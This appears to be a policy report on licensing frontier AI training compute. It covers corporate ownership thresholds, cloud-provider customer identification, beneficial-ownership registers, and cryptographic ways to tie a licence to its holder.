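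The two rules cover different companies. The Singapore subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese company may currently be able to buy ordinary American office computers without a licence, but it needs one for H200s. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company that is not on any blacklist also needs a licence for H200s. The May guidance gives no ownership percentage, so it is unclear whether K has a Chinese ultimate parent if X is Chinese and the businessman with 51 percent is Malaysian.

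### The case for a fixed percentage

Everyone who applies a fixed percentage to the same share register gets the same answer. A seller can do this in minutes without reading private contracts, and a company can work out in advance whether a sale of shares will change its position. According to Davis Polk, OFAC chose this clarity over a rule that would have reached more companies. Under a percentage rule, DISH's 85 percent stakes in Northstar and SNR would have settled that case without a study of their contracts.

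The drawback is that an owner who knows the percentage can keep its stake just below it. BIS invited comments on whether 50 percent was too high. A limit of 25 percent would cover K, but X could then reduce its stake to 24 percent, and the rule would affect a larger number of honest companies that have a listed investor. No percentage would help against an owner who does not appear on the register, like the Korean investors who own hospitals in a doctor's name.

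Sellers may also be unable to get the ownership figures. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that no screening tool has complete ownership data, and questions whether full compliance is feasible if BIS punishes sellers for stakes their tools did not show. This is a strong objection to strict liability but a weaker one to the percentage itself, since a test of practical control would need even more information.

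A regulator could use both tests. It could restrict any company that is at least half owned by barred developers, and ask who controls the company when their stake is smaller. A cloud provider could apply the 50% threshold and leave judgements about control to the regulator.

### Why a licence should not spread like a ban

Suppose an AI regulator has barred developer D. It would want the ban to cover D's subsidiaries, because otherwise D could register a new one and apply again through it. It should probably also go further than BIS did, because the Affiliates Rule extends restrictions only to companies that a listed company owns. Under a similar rule for AI licences, D's parent could set up a sister company, move D's engineers there and apply for a licence. The regulator could prevent this by extending the ban to D's ultimate parent and every company it controls.

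If a ban covers too many companies, an honest subsidiary loses business until the regulator exempts it, as BIS can do for affiliates that pose no significant risk of diversion. But if Company A's licence for a run of 10^26 operations also covered its affiliates, a developer that nobody has examined, such as A's sister company B, could obtain 60,000 chips.

Using the same arithmetic for both would also produce contradictions. If A and D each own half of a joint venture, a 50 percent rule would make the venture both licensed and barred. In that case, the ban should take precedence. BIS took a similar approach to licence exceptions, which allow certain exports without a licence. A company with several listed owners cannot use an exception if only one of them qualifies for it.

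American rules pass some permissions down to subsidiaries. For example, the new licence requirement for sending chips to Malaysia exempts qualifying customers with an American ultimate parent, according to Morrison Foerster. That may be reasonable if the aim is to keep chips out of China, because an American parent has a lot to lose if its subsidiary diverts them. But having an American parent would be a poor reason to let a subsidiary train a frontier model, since the parent's nationality is no evidence of the subsidiary's safety testing.

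The simplest licence would cover A alone. Provider P would check that the name and registration number on the contract match those on the licence, and would refuse B. Such a licence is easy to check but awkward for a group that signs all its cloud contracts through B.

Alternatively, the licence could name B and state what B may do. It might allow B to sign the contract and pay, while requiring A's staff to direct the run and A to keep the weights. P would then have to check B's role as well as its name. The regulator should keep the list of affiliates in an online register, because a printed one would soon be out of date. The regulator should also make clear that A and B share one allowance. Otherwise a licence for one run might permit four if it named three affiliates.

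A licence for "A and its affiliates" would be much riskier. P would have to trace chains of ownership itself, and A could let a new company use the licence by buying 50 percent of that company. If A owned 60 percent of a company that owned 60 percent of a developer, the link-by-link method would also let that developer train under A's licence, even though outsiders would hold a 64 percent economic share in it.

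### Sales and mergers

Even a licence limited to A can end up with a different owner, because somebody can buy A.

| Event | What P would notice | What should happen to the licence |
|---|---|---|
| A new owner buys 60 percent of A's shares | Probably nothing | The regulator suspends it until it has examined the buyer |
| A merges into another company and ceases to exist | A new name on the contract | It ends, and the merged company applies for its own |
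| A sells its code and data, and its engineers leave with them | Perhaps new people logging in | The regulator suspends it, because A may now be a shell |
| A sells B, an affiliate named on the licence | Probably nothing | The regulator removes B from the register on the day of the sale |

The sale of shares is the most dangerous of these, because A keeps its name, registration number and bank account, so P's checks would give the same results as before. A should have to notify the regulator before the sale goes through, and lose the licence if it does not.

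If A's shares trade on a stock exchange, A cannot report every purchase, so the reporting duty could apply when anyone is about to reach 25 percent, the figure Egan and Heim use to identify a beneficial owner, and again at 50 percent. It should also apply when someone gains the right to appoint most of the directors, whatever their stake. An option to buy A should count from the day A's owners sign it, since the buyer may start giving instructions long before it owns any shares.

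OFAC's warning about timing would also be useful for frontier AI licences. If a small company sells itself a month after receiving a licence, the buyer may mainly want the licence, so the regulator should ask what else the company had that was worth the price.

A sale might also take place halfway through a 90-day run, after A has spent about $130 million on chips. Stopping the run at once could waste all of that. The regulator could instead let A's existing engineers finish while P prevents anyone from copying the weights out of its data centre. P would release the model once the regulator approved the buyer or, if it refused, once A's owners called off the sale.

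## Customer identification for cloud providers and beneficial-ownership checks

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners. A frontier AI licence would need a similar check. The department has never finalised the rule, but the text is detailed enough to show where a front company would get past it.

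The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), began as a measure against hackers who rent American servers, attack someone and move on before investigators can trace them. President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added duties for foreign resellers and reports on large training runs. Because of this history, the rule would cover almost any rented computing, however small, including free trials. Egan and Heim, by contrast, would initially set their threshold for detailed checks at about the amount of computing used to train models like GPT-4.

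### What the provider would collect

Each provider would write its own "customer identification programme" and certify it to the department every year. The full text, in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists what the provider must get from a foreign customer before opening an account, including the customer's legal name and any trading names, its address, the places it will use the service from, the country under whose law it was formed and the names of its beneficial owners. The provider must also record payment details, such as a card or bank account number, and the internet address and time of each login.

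The payment details would identify the account that paid, but not who funded it. When Hao Global passed Fortune Global's $1.5 million on to Lenovo, such a record would have listed only Hao Global's bank account.

BIS left out national identification numbers because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Egan and Heim propose collecting one for every beneficial owner, along with a date of birth, nationality and home address. The number matters when two providers want to know whether they have the same customer.

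The rule's largest gap is its exemption for Americans. It stops applying to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are "US persons", a term that includes any company formed under American law and anyone located in the United States. A front company registered in Houston, as Hao Global was, would therefore be exempt if its owner also lived there. The provider would have to make reasonable efforts to confirm that the customer was American, but would not have to ask whom it was buying for. An AI licence could not have this exemption, because an American developer can borrow a licence as easily as a foreign one.

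### Five owners with 20 percent each

The proposed rule uses the same test of beneficial ownership as Egan and Heim, a stake of at least 25 percent or "substantial control". The control criterion covers people who run a company without owning much of it.

Suppose five people each own 20 percent of Company G, which wants to rent chips from provider P. One of the five appoints all the directors, and the other four go along with whatever he wants. P asks who owns at least 25 percent, and G truthfully answers that nobody does. Lowering the limit to 20 percent would catch all five, but G could then bring in a sixth owner and divide the shares equally, leaving each owner with about 16.7 percent.

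P then asks who has substantial control, and the answer should include the man who appoints the directors. The US Treasury's ownership-reporting rule, which has the same test, explicitly includes the power to appoint or remove most of the directors. BIS did not specify this in its proposal and asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

Whether P finds him depends on where his power comes from. If G's articles of association give him the right to appoint directors, P can read them, and Egan and Heim propose that providers collect such documents. If the right is in a private agreement between the five, P will see the agreement only if one of them hands it over. If the other four simply do as he says, there is no document for P to find, and G can leave the answer blank.

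A company with no identified beneficial owner may not look suspicious. Under international standards for banks, a bank that cannot find anyone who passes either test identifies the company's senior manager instead. P could do the same and end up with a complete form naming a chief executive whom the real controller hired last month. An AI regulator should treat "no beneficial owner" as a reason to ask more questions. It could ask the directors separately who recruited them, and ask each of the five shareholders how they paid for their shares. If all the money came from one bank account, the equal stakes are weak evidence that the five are independent owners.

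### Verifying the answers

The provider would have to form a "reasonable belief" about the true identity of each foreign customer and beneficial owner. It could use documents, other methods such as database searches, or both, and could adjust its checks to the risk. The customer would have to report any new beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically recheck its information. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last active.

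A provider that cannot verify a customer might refuse the account, close it, or allow restricted use while it keeps checking. Restricted use makes sense for a customer with a small website. But a developer with 60,000 chips could do about 8 percent of a 90-day run in a week, so P should finish checking a customer of that size before it releases any chips.

Providers could also apply to skip the identity checks if they ran an approved programme for detecting abuse, although they would still have to report large training runs. This exemption may be reasonable when the aim is to stop hacking, because an attack often leaves signs. But a training run under a borrowed licence looks like any other, so an AI regulator should not offer the same exemption.

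### Reports on large training runs

A provider would have to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. BIS left the size threshold to later rules. The report would give the customer's ultimate beneficial owner, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the trainer protected model weights, and any unauthorised access to them in the past four years.

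This wording covers some subcontracted training. In two of the rule's worked examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign one. In one of them, the American company uses machines housed in a third company's building, and the American company has to file the report. This is sensible because the trainer knows who its client is, and the building's owner may not.

The report is only a notice, however, and nobody has to approve the run. The provider has 15 days to file after the transaction or after learning of it. If a 90-day run began on the day of the deal, one-sixth of it could be over before the provider files, which is about $43 million of Company A's $260 million order. If a foreign reseller makes the sale, the department might not hear about it for 30 days.

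The duty also depends on "knowledge", in the same broad sense as in the export rules. If A hid its foreign client well, P would have nothing to report. If P knew and didn't report it, the civil penalty could reach twice the value of the transaction, or $520 million for A's order, which would be enough to worry even a large provider.

### What foreign resellers would owe

An American provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. The provider would have to give the department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider knew the reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

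P would therefore see the reseller's procedures but not normally its customer list. Large training runs are the exception, because the reseller would report them to P, which would pass the report on. If A were a foreign reseller and C the developer using its chips, P would learn C's name from that report, provided A told the truth.

American resellers would count as providers and have the same duties, but they could adopt their supplier's programme. A foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as an American provider, so a customer whom P turned away in Virginia might try P's subsidiary in another country.

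### Where the rule and the bills stand

AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a post by a company that sells identity checks, still described the final version as pending in 2026. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the proposal's training reports and its duties for foreign resellers. That revocation did not cover Trump's own 2021 order, which calls for the identity checks.

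BIS has since turned to export controls, but its November 2026 rule on remote access has no general requirement to identify foreign customers.

Congress may let BIS require licences for remote access to chips, not just for their movement. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant this power, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the power would apply only where using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill would make it easier to require customer checks, but BIS would still have to write the rules.

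The Remote Access Security Act went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It had not been enacted by June 2026, when the campaign group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the committee's chairman backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the group has three bills, and the main one would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips a generation ahead of the H200. It is unclear whether the Remote Access Security Act is one of the other two.

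### Warning signs and sharing between providers

The proposed rule concentrates on opening an account, while Egan and Heim pay more attention to what happens afterwards. They would have providers re-check a customer that buys much more computing than its stated project needs, or that says it is running a finished model but seems to be training one. Other warning signs include large flows of data to or from a country of concern, and managers who currently work with research institutions there. Providers would report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government.

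One suggested sign is a customer from a country on the high-risk list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In August 2023 the list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Checking for this sign would have helped little in the chip cases, because the buyers had addresses in places such as Florida, Texas and Singapore.

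Egan and Heim expect customers to split their orders, as bank customers did when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000. They suggest alerts when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the computing threshold. A developer that split its order between P and provider Q, staying just below the threshold at each, would set off both alerts at both companies. Neither company would know about the other order unless they shared information.

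Comparing customer lists could break American competition law, because P and Q are rivals and the lists are commercially sensitive. Egan and Heim want the authorities to publish guidance on this, and note that officials have already said well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to be a problem. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

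The method depends on accurate and consistent lists. If P has "Wei Zhang" and Q has "Zhang Wei", a simple comparison finds no match, even if they are the same person. If both have "Wei Zhang", they may be two different people. A national identification number would settle most such cases. Leaving it out saves work when the account opens but makes sharing much less useful later. No identifier would help if the developer used two shell companies with different nominal owners.

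Providers may also ignore their duties. Egan and Heim describe how American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, reports rose sharply and customers became more evasive.

### Emails to 3,700 sellers of companies

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks directly by posing as consultants who wanted to form a company and keep their involvement confidential. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), they describe sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 corporate service providers in 182 countries. These firms set up companies for other people, and international standards require them to identify their customers.

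The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email. The basic version came from an apparently low-risk customer. In others, the customer's nationality and line of work suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some versions mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The apparent terrorist financier got fewer replies, but many firms seemed indifferent to obvious signs of risk. Mentioning the rules did not make firms stricter. Offering to pay extra made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

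These percentages leave out firms that never answered, some of which may have been refusing. The researchers did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The emails are more than a decade old, and many countries have tightened their rules since. But the random assignment makes the comparison between versions convincing, and the effect of extra money is a bad sign for how carefully a cloud provider would check a customer placing a $260 million order.

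The results also mean P should not trust a certificate of incorporation more because it comes from Delaware or London. A regulator could test cloud providers the same way, by sending them orders from invented developers and counting how many ask the right questions. GAO tested sellers of radioactive material this way with only a few fake companies, but an experiment by email could cover every large cloud provider.

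### Registers of owners

P could compare G's answers with a government register of beneficial owners, if the country has a good one. FATF's standard, which it strengthened in March 2022, requires countries to have a register or an equally effective alternative. The information must be accurate, which means someone has checked it against reliable, independent sources. FATF publishes its assessments and lists the worst performers, but it cannot fine a country that falls short.

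The United States began collecting the names of companies' owners in January 2024, and Egan and Heim hoped this would make shell companies less of a problem. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, to spare small businesses the burden of reporting. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out their American owners. Cloud providers could not have searched the register anyway, but investigators lost a quick way to find out who was behind a company like Janford Realtor.

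Britain has instead tightened its checks. Its public register has listed "people with significant control" since 2016, but for years it mostly recorded whatever companies declared. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, which runs the register, or to an authorised agent. The requirement also covers people with significant control, and existing directors and owners had a year to comply.

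This check shows that the named person exists and is who they claim to be, but not that they own the shares. Someone who lends their real name and passport to a hidden owner will pass, just as a Korean doctor who fronts for an investor is a real doctor. The British ownership test applies only above 25 percent, so four owners with exactly 25 percent each would escape it, whereas the American proposal would cover all four. But British law separately covers anyone with the right to appoint most of the directors, so the man behind Company G should have to register.

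In November 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a requirement that member states open their beneficial-ownership registers to the public. The court ruled, in a case brought against Luxembourg's register, that the requirement interfered too much with owners' privacy and control of their personal data. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. It also lets those in charge of the registers carry out checks, even at a company's premises. Member states had until July 2026 to put the new access rules into law. Banks can use the registers to check their customers, but EU law does not give cloud providers the same access. An AI licensing scheme would have to give cloud providers access or have the regulator search the registers on their behalf.

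### Cost, privacy and people who lie

BIS estimated that its rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many resellers the rule would affect, so it assumed 25 firms for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one. Checking a new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. In the high estimate, firms spend slightly more on updating their written programmes ($72.8 million) than on checking customers ($71.5 million), which suggests that BIS could make the rule much less expensive by asking for less paperwork.

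Twenty minutes is too little time to investigate a company like G. But even 100 hours at BIS's rate of $118 an hour would cost only $11,800. Cost is therefore a problem for small accounts, as it is with resellers, but not for an order like A's. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial firms spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but banks have far more customers to check than there are frontier model developers.

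i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the rule would harm people who value the privacy and security of their data, and ultimately national security. A provider that holds copies of its customers' identity documents does become a better target for thieves. The proposed rule answers this by limiting which employees may see the records and requiring measures such as encryption. Egan and Heim's answer is to check far fewer people, and to rely on billing data instead of looking at customers' code. Neither answer helps a customer who does not want the American government to know about a confidential project.

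Critics also complain that the rule's targets will evade it. Some commenters told BIS that hackers were clever enough to avoid identity checks, and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The objection is serious in the case of hackers, who need only a few servers for a short time and can use a stolen card. But a developer that needs 60,000 chips for 90 days has to deal with salespeople, sign a contract and move hundreds of millions of dollars, so the provider has many more chances to notice a lie.

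Customers may also go to providers in other countries. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, called the identity checks an important step, but wanted BIS to hold back the training reports until allies had adopted matching rules. Egan and Heim would also start with diplomacy, and note that the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries or companies that refused to take part. BIS already uses chip exports to put pressure on foreign data centres.

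Nominee owners, who hold shares for somebody else, are harder to deal with. FATF says countries should either make nominees disclose whom they act for, or license them and make them keep that information. Honest nominees, such as law firms that hold shares for clients, can comply easily, but a nominee whom D has paid to keep quiet will not. The disclosure duty still helps, because it makes keeping quiet an offence and gives the nominee a reason to talk once investigators arrive.

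### What to check once, and what to check for each order

If ten providers each investigated Company A's ownership, they would repeat the same work and might reach different conclusions. A regulator that issues licences can investigate once and more thoroughly, because it can demand to see private agreements and punish false answers. But it cannot know in advance who will try to use A's licence, or who will pay for a particular order.

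| Question | Regulator, before issuing the licence | Provider, for each order |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns A? | Traces every owner to a human being and verifies their identity | Asks the regulator whether the record is still current |
| Who controls A? | Reads the shareholder agreements and interviews the directors | Reports instructions from anyone not on the record |
| Is A a real developer? | Visits the premises and checks the careers of senior staff | Confirms that the person placing the order works for A |
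| Where does the money come from? | Examines A's accounts and investors | Identifies who pays for this order, and asks about unexplained third parties |
| Who will use the chips and get the model? | Approves any clients, affiliates and contractors | Asks A for names and compares them with the licence |

Ownership checks go out of date, so the regulator should repeat its check every year and whenever A reports a change. P should also tell the regulator about anything that does not fit, even if P goes ahead with the order. A small mismatch, such as an unfamiliar company paying a deposit, may mean more to a regulator that has heard about the same company from Q.

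This division would also answer part of the privacy complaint, because P would not need copies of the passports of G's five owners. It could send the regulator G's registration number and get back G's licence status, the names of the people authorised to act for G and the date of the last ownership check.

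## Tying a licence to keys, people and accounts

The regulator can send provider P a list of the people who may act for Company A, but P still has to find out whether the person ordering 60,000 chips is one of them. Names, letterheads and passport scans are easy to copy. Companies already use cryptographic keys, which are much harder to copy, to prove their identity and control access to cloud accounts. These keys can stop almost anyone who has forged or copied a licence, but they do much less to stop a licence holder willing to use its own key for somebody else.

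### A licence that lists the holder's key

A key pair is two large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a message, the owner uses the private key and the message to calculate another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but cannot in practice use the public key to work out the private key or forge other signatures.

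The regulator's own signature shows that a licence is genuine. For holder binding, the regulator also writes A's public key into the licence before signing it. When someone presents the licence, P takes four steps:

1. P checks the regulator's signature on the licence.
2. P generates a random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the presenter.
3. The presenter signs the challenge with its private key and returns it.
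4. P checks this signature against the public key in the licence.

Suppose F, the front company in the earlier example, has a perfect copy of A's licence. The copy passes step 1, but F cannot complete step 3 because it does not have A's private key. If F replaced A's public key with its own, the regulator's signature would no longer match the licence. F could not reuse an answer A gave last week either, because P picks a new 256-bit number each time, from about 10^77 possible values.

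F might still trick A. It could pose as P's technical support, forward P's challenge to A and ask for a signature "to test the connection". P can guard against this by asking for a signature on a statement that includes the challenge, the account number, the account's owner and the size of the order. An honest officer who read it would see that she was approving an account for F.

### How the vLEI links officers to a company

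The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) explains that financial regulators introduced it after the 2008 crisis because they had struggled to work out which firms were exposed to which. Each code links to a record of the company's name, address, and direct and ultimate parents, and the company must renew this record every year. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit organisation in Switzerland, runs the system.

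Anyone can look up A's LEI and quote it, so quoting it doesn't prove a connection to A. The verifiable LEI (vLEI), which became an international standard in 2024, adds cryptographic keys. GLEIF authorises issuers, an issuer gives A a digital credential, and A's representatives authorise credentials for individual officers. Each credential refers to the one above it, so P could follow the chain from an officer up to GLEIF.

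GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) tells a company to appoint at least three representatives if it has enough suitable people. If it appoints two or more, at least two must sign for the company's credential. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to lend A's identity without the others knowing.

A company with only one employee or authorised signatory needs just one signature, and the same person can represent the company, authorise a credential for an officer and be that officer. Many shell companies would qualify for this exception. An AI regulator could refuse to allow it, since a developer with one employee has no obvious need for a frontier AI licence.

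Suppose A wants a credential for one of its directors. GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out the steps:

- **Identity.** A's representatives check the director's identity, or just her legal name if they already know her well. They may use a contractor for this.
- **Control of the key.** She creates a digital identifier with its own key. In a live session, usually a video meeting, a representative sends her a challenge made for that session, and she signs it. GLEIF bans video filters and avatars from these meetings.
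- **Authorisation.** A's representatives sign an authorisation for the issuer that includes her role and her identifier.
- **Independent check.** The issuer confirms her role from an official source, such as a business register. If it can't, it needs certified or notarised company documents, such as board minutes. It then holds its own live session with a new challenge.
- **Issue.** Two of the issuer's employees sign the credential, and she signs to accept it.

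An impostor would find this difficult, but a real director paid by the barred developer D would find it much easier, because all her answers would be true.

A must revoke her credential when she leaves the job, but it might forget, so P should check the business register itself before a large order. If GLEIF terminates an issuer, that issuer's credentials may remain usable for up to 90 days, which is the length of A's whole training run. P should therefore also check that the issuer is still in good standing.

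GLEIF acknowledges that a valid credential "does not assert that the Legal Entity is trustworthy, honest" or law-abiding. The company is liable if its officers misuse their credentials. Birch similarly says that the credential of a software agent acting for a business is "just a well-signed statement about nobody" if the business is a shell company.

### Who uses the vLEI

More than 3.1 million LEIs were active at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026). Birch compares a similar figure with the more than 625 million companies in a Moody's database, which means only about one company in 200 has an LEI. Most companies with an LEI need it to satisfy a regulator.

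The vLEI is at an earlier stage. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* says that six new issuers joined that year. Burt's *JV including Toppan wins subsidy for PoC to use vLEIs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Japanese joint venture won a subsidy to try out vLEIs in Osaka Prefecture as a way to simplify checks on exporters seeking finance. Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer* reports that TrustAsia, another new issuer, plans to explore using vLEIs to make signed PDFs more trustworthy.

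Low coverage should not matter much for AI licences, because very few companies train models with 10^26 operations and a regulator could make each of them get a vLEI before applying. A's entry would also give P a stable number to search for, whichever trading name A used. But the record of A's parents comes with the LEI, and GLEIF reports an overall renewal rate of only 57.1 percent, so the regulator would still have to check ownership itself.

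### The European Business Wallet

The European Business Wallet would be a digital wallet for companies in the European Union. Firms could use it to prove their identity, sign documents, and store and share verified licences, permits and certificates, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities*. They could also use it to manage who may represent them, according to Biometric Update's *EU Council advances business wallet framework for corporate digital identity*. If the EU ever issued frontier AI licences, A could keep its licence in the same wallet as the proof that its director may sign for it.

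The wallet is not yet law. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 9 June 2026, but the European Parliament had not agreed its own. EU leaders want a deal before the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*.

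Companies would not have to use the wallet, but the Commission would consider within three years whether to make it compulsory. Public bodies, presumably including an AI regulator in the EU, would have 24 months to start accepting it. That duty would not cover a private cloud provider such as P, so the licence could require P to accept the wallet.

The wallet and the vLEI would both help P establish that a director can act for A, but neither includes a check on whose training run she is ordering.

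### Access tokens that work only with the right key

Once A has an account, its staff and software use it thousands of times a day, so two officers cannot approve every request. Cloud services usually deal with this by giving each user or program an access token after login. An ordinary token is a string of characters that works for whoever has it until it expires. If an engineer emails her token to C, the developer in the reseller example, C can use the chips.

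Two internet standards tie a token to a key. One is *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues. The user's program proves that it has a private key when it opens a secure connection, and the token contains a short code calculated from the matching certificate. The cloud service checks that code against the certificate used for the connection and rejects a token that arrives over anybody else's connection.

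*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023, RFC 9449) describes a way to get a similar result without relying on the connection. For each request, the program signs a small proof containing the web address it is contacting, the time and a unique number. Someone who copies the proof and the token cannot use them for a different request, and the service can detect if they repeat the same one.

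These standards check that whoever uses an account's token has the matching key, much as a challenge does for a licence. C can't use a copied token without the key. But A can let C's engineers send commands through A's own computer, which has the token and the key, and P would receive correctly signed requests from A.

A token does not by itself show which company is behind a key. *A SATP Core Binding for vLEI Identities* (Smith, 2025), an individual draft on transferring digital assets between networks, describes a way to link the keys of the machines that handle a transfer to the vLEI of the company responsible for them. P could do the same with the machines that start A's training jobs.

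### An illustrative procedure for A at P

The following procedure is an illustration that nobody has proposed in this form. It combines the vLEI's live challenges, the online check that sellers of radioactive material use, and tokens tied to keys.

1. **The regulator verifies A.** It visits A, traces its owners and holds a live session with three of its officers, each of whom signs a fresh challenge.
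2. **The regulator issues the licence.** The licence contains A's LEI, the three officers' public keys, the limit of 10^26 operations, the permitted providers and the storage system that may receive the weights.
3. **Two officers link the licence to one account.** P sends them a statement with the account number, the number of chip-hours, the start date, the payer and a random challenge. Both officers sign it.
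4. **P confirms the link with the regulator.** The regulator checks that the licence is current and that A has not already linked it to an account elsewhere. It then records the link and alerts A's third officer, who did not sign. P releases no chips until it has the regulator's answer.
5. **P issues tokens.** A's officers sign a list of administrators and engineers. Each person gets tokens that last an hour and work only with a key in that person's own security device.
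6. **Changes trigger a new check.** A must tell the regulator about a new owner. P looks out for a new administrator, payer or user.
7. **P closes the account.** It sends the weights to the permitted storage system and reports how many operations the run used.

Step 4 prevents A from using a licence for one run at both P and Q, because the regulator would refuse the second link. If A needs two providers, the regulator can divide the 10^26 operations between them.

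The new checks in step 6 don't have to stop the run. Stopping it for every staff change would be very expensive, because 60,000 idle chips cost $120,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour and a team of engineers changes often. If A hires an engineer on day 20, P can refuse her a token until an officer signs for her, while everyone else keeps working. If an unfamiliar company starts paying the bill, P can let the run continue on money it has already received and ask the regulator what to do. If A's owners sell it, P holds back the weights, as in the earlier example of a sale halfway through a run.

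The procedure has different effects depending on whether A knows about the misuse.

| Case | If A has not agreed | If A has agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Its affiliate B orders the chips | B cannot sign the challenge, so P refuses | A's officers sign, and B's staff may direct the run unnoticed |
| F presents A's licence on behalf of D | A forged letter is useless without A's keys | A opens the account itself, and D no longer needs F |
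| C uses chips that A has bought | A copied token fails | A lists C's engineers as its own or relays their commands |
| A trains a model for its client E | Does not arise, because A does the work | Every check succeeds if A conceals E |

The left-hand column shows an improvement on paper licences, under which a forged letter might well have been enough. The procedure also stops some of the careless lending in the right-hand column. For example, B's manager could not borrow the licence just by asking a friend in A's legal department for a copy.

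When a holder lends its licence deliberately, the procedure helps mainly by creating evidence. Two officers have signed a statement about who is paying and which account they are using, and others have signed a list of engineers. If these turn out to be false, the officers will find it hard to blame a misunderstood telephone call. Employees may also be less willing to sign a lie with their own keys than to keep quiet about someone else's.

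### Non-transferable credentials

Cryptographers were thinking about credential lending in the 1990s. *Pseudonym Systems* (Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues, 1999) studied systems in which people use different names with different organisations and can still prove that they hold a credential, such as a driving licence. In earlier systems, someone could buy an online subscription and share the credential with all their friends. Little discouraged this, because the buyer could still use the subscription.

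Lysyanskaya and colleagues discourage users from sharing credentials by tying each credential to the user's master private key, which is also valuable outside the system, for instance because it can sign legal or financial documents. If Alice gives Bob enough information to use one of her credentials, she has effectively given him the master key, and he could sign contracts in her name. Their definition of a user includes businesses.

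To see why Alice can't give Bob a weaker key that works only for the subscription, consider a simple proof of the kind that cryptographers use. Alice has a secret number x. She picks a random number r and commits herself to it without revealing it. The checker sends a challenge c, and she answers with:

s = r + c × x

Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides x, but the small version shows the principle. If x is 7 and r is 5, the answer to a challenge of 2 is 19, and the answer to a challenge of 3 is 26. Anyone who had both answers could recover the secret:

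(26 − 19) / (3 − 2) = 7

Alice uses a new r each time, so a checker never gets two such answers. But if Bob had a program that could answer any challenge, he could run it once, return it to the moment just after it picked r, and run it again with a different challenge. The two answers would give him x, so any program that lets Bob answer for Alice without her help must contain her secret in some form.

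This deters Alice from lending but doesn't stop her if she is willing to hand over the master key. Lysyanskaya and colleagues write that they "cannot prevent this attack". They also rely on an authority to register users whose keys are worth protecting, and warn that a dishonest authority could let in people with nothing to lose. A shell company is the obvious corporate example of such a user.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya pointed out in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001) that a valuable outside key does not always exist. Their alternative is "all-or-nothing" sharing, in which lending one credential gives the borrower all the lender's credentials in the system. Roughly, the user has to encrypt her secret keys with one another, so that anybody who has one can unlock the rest.

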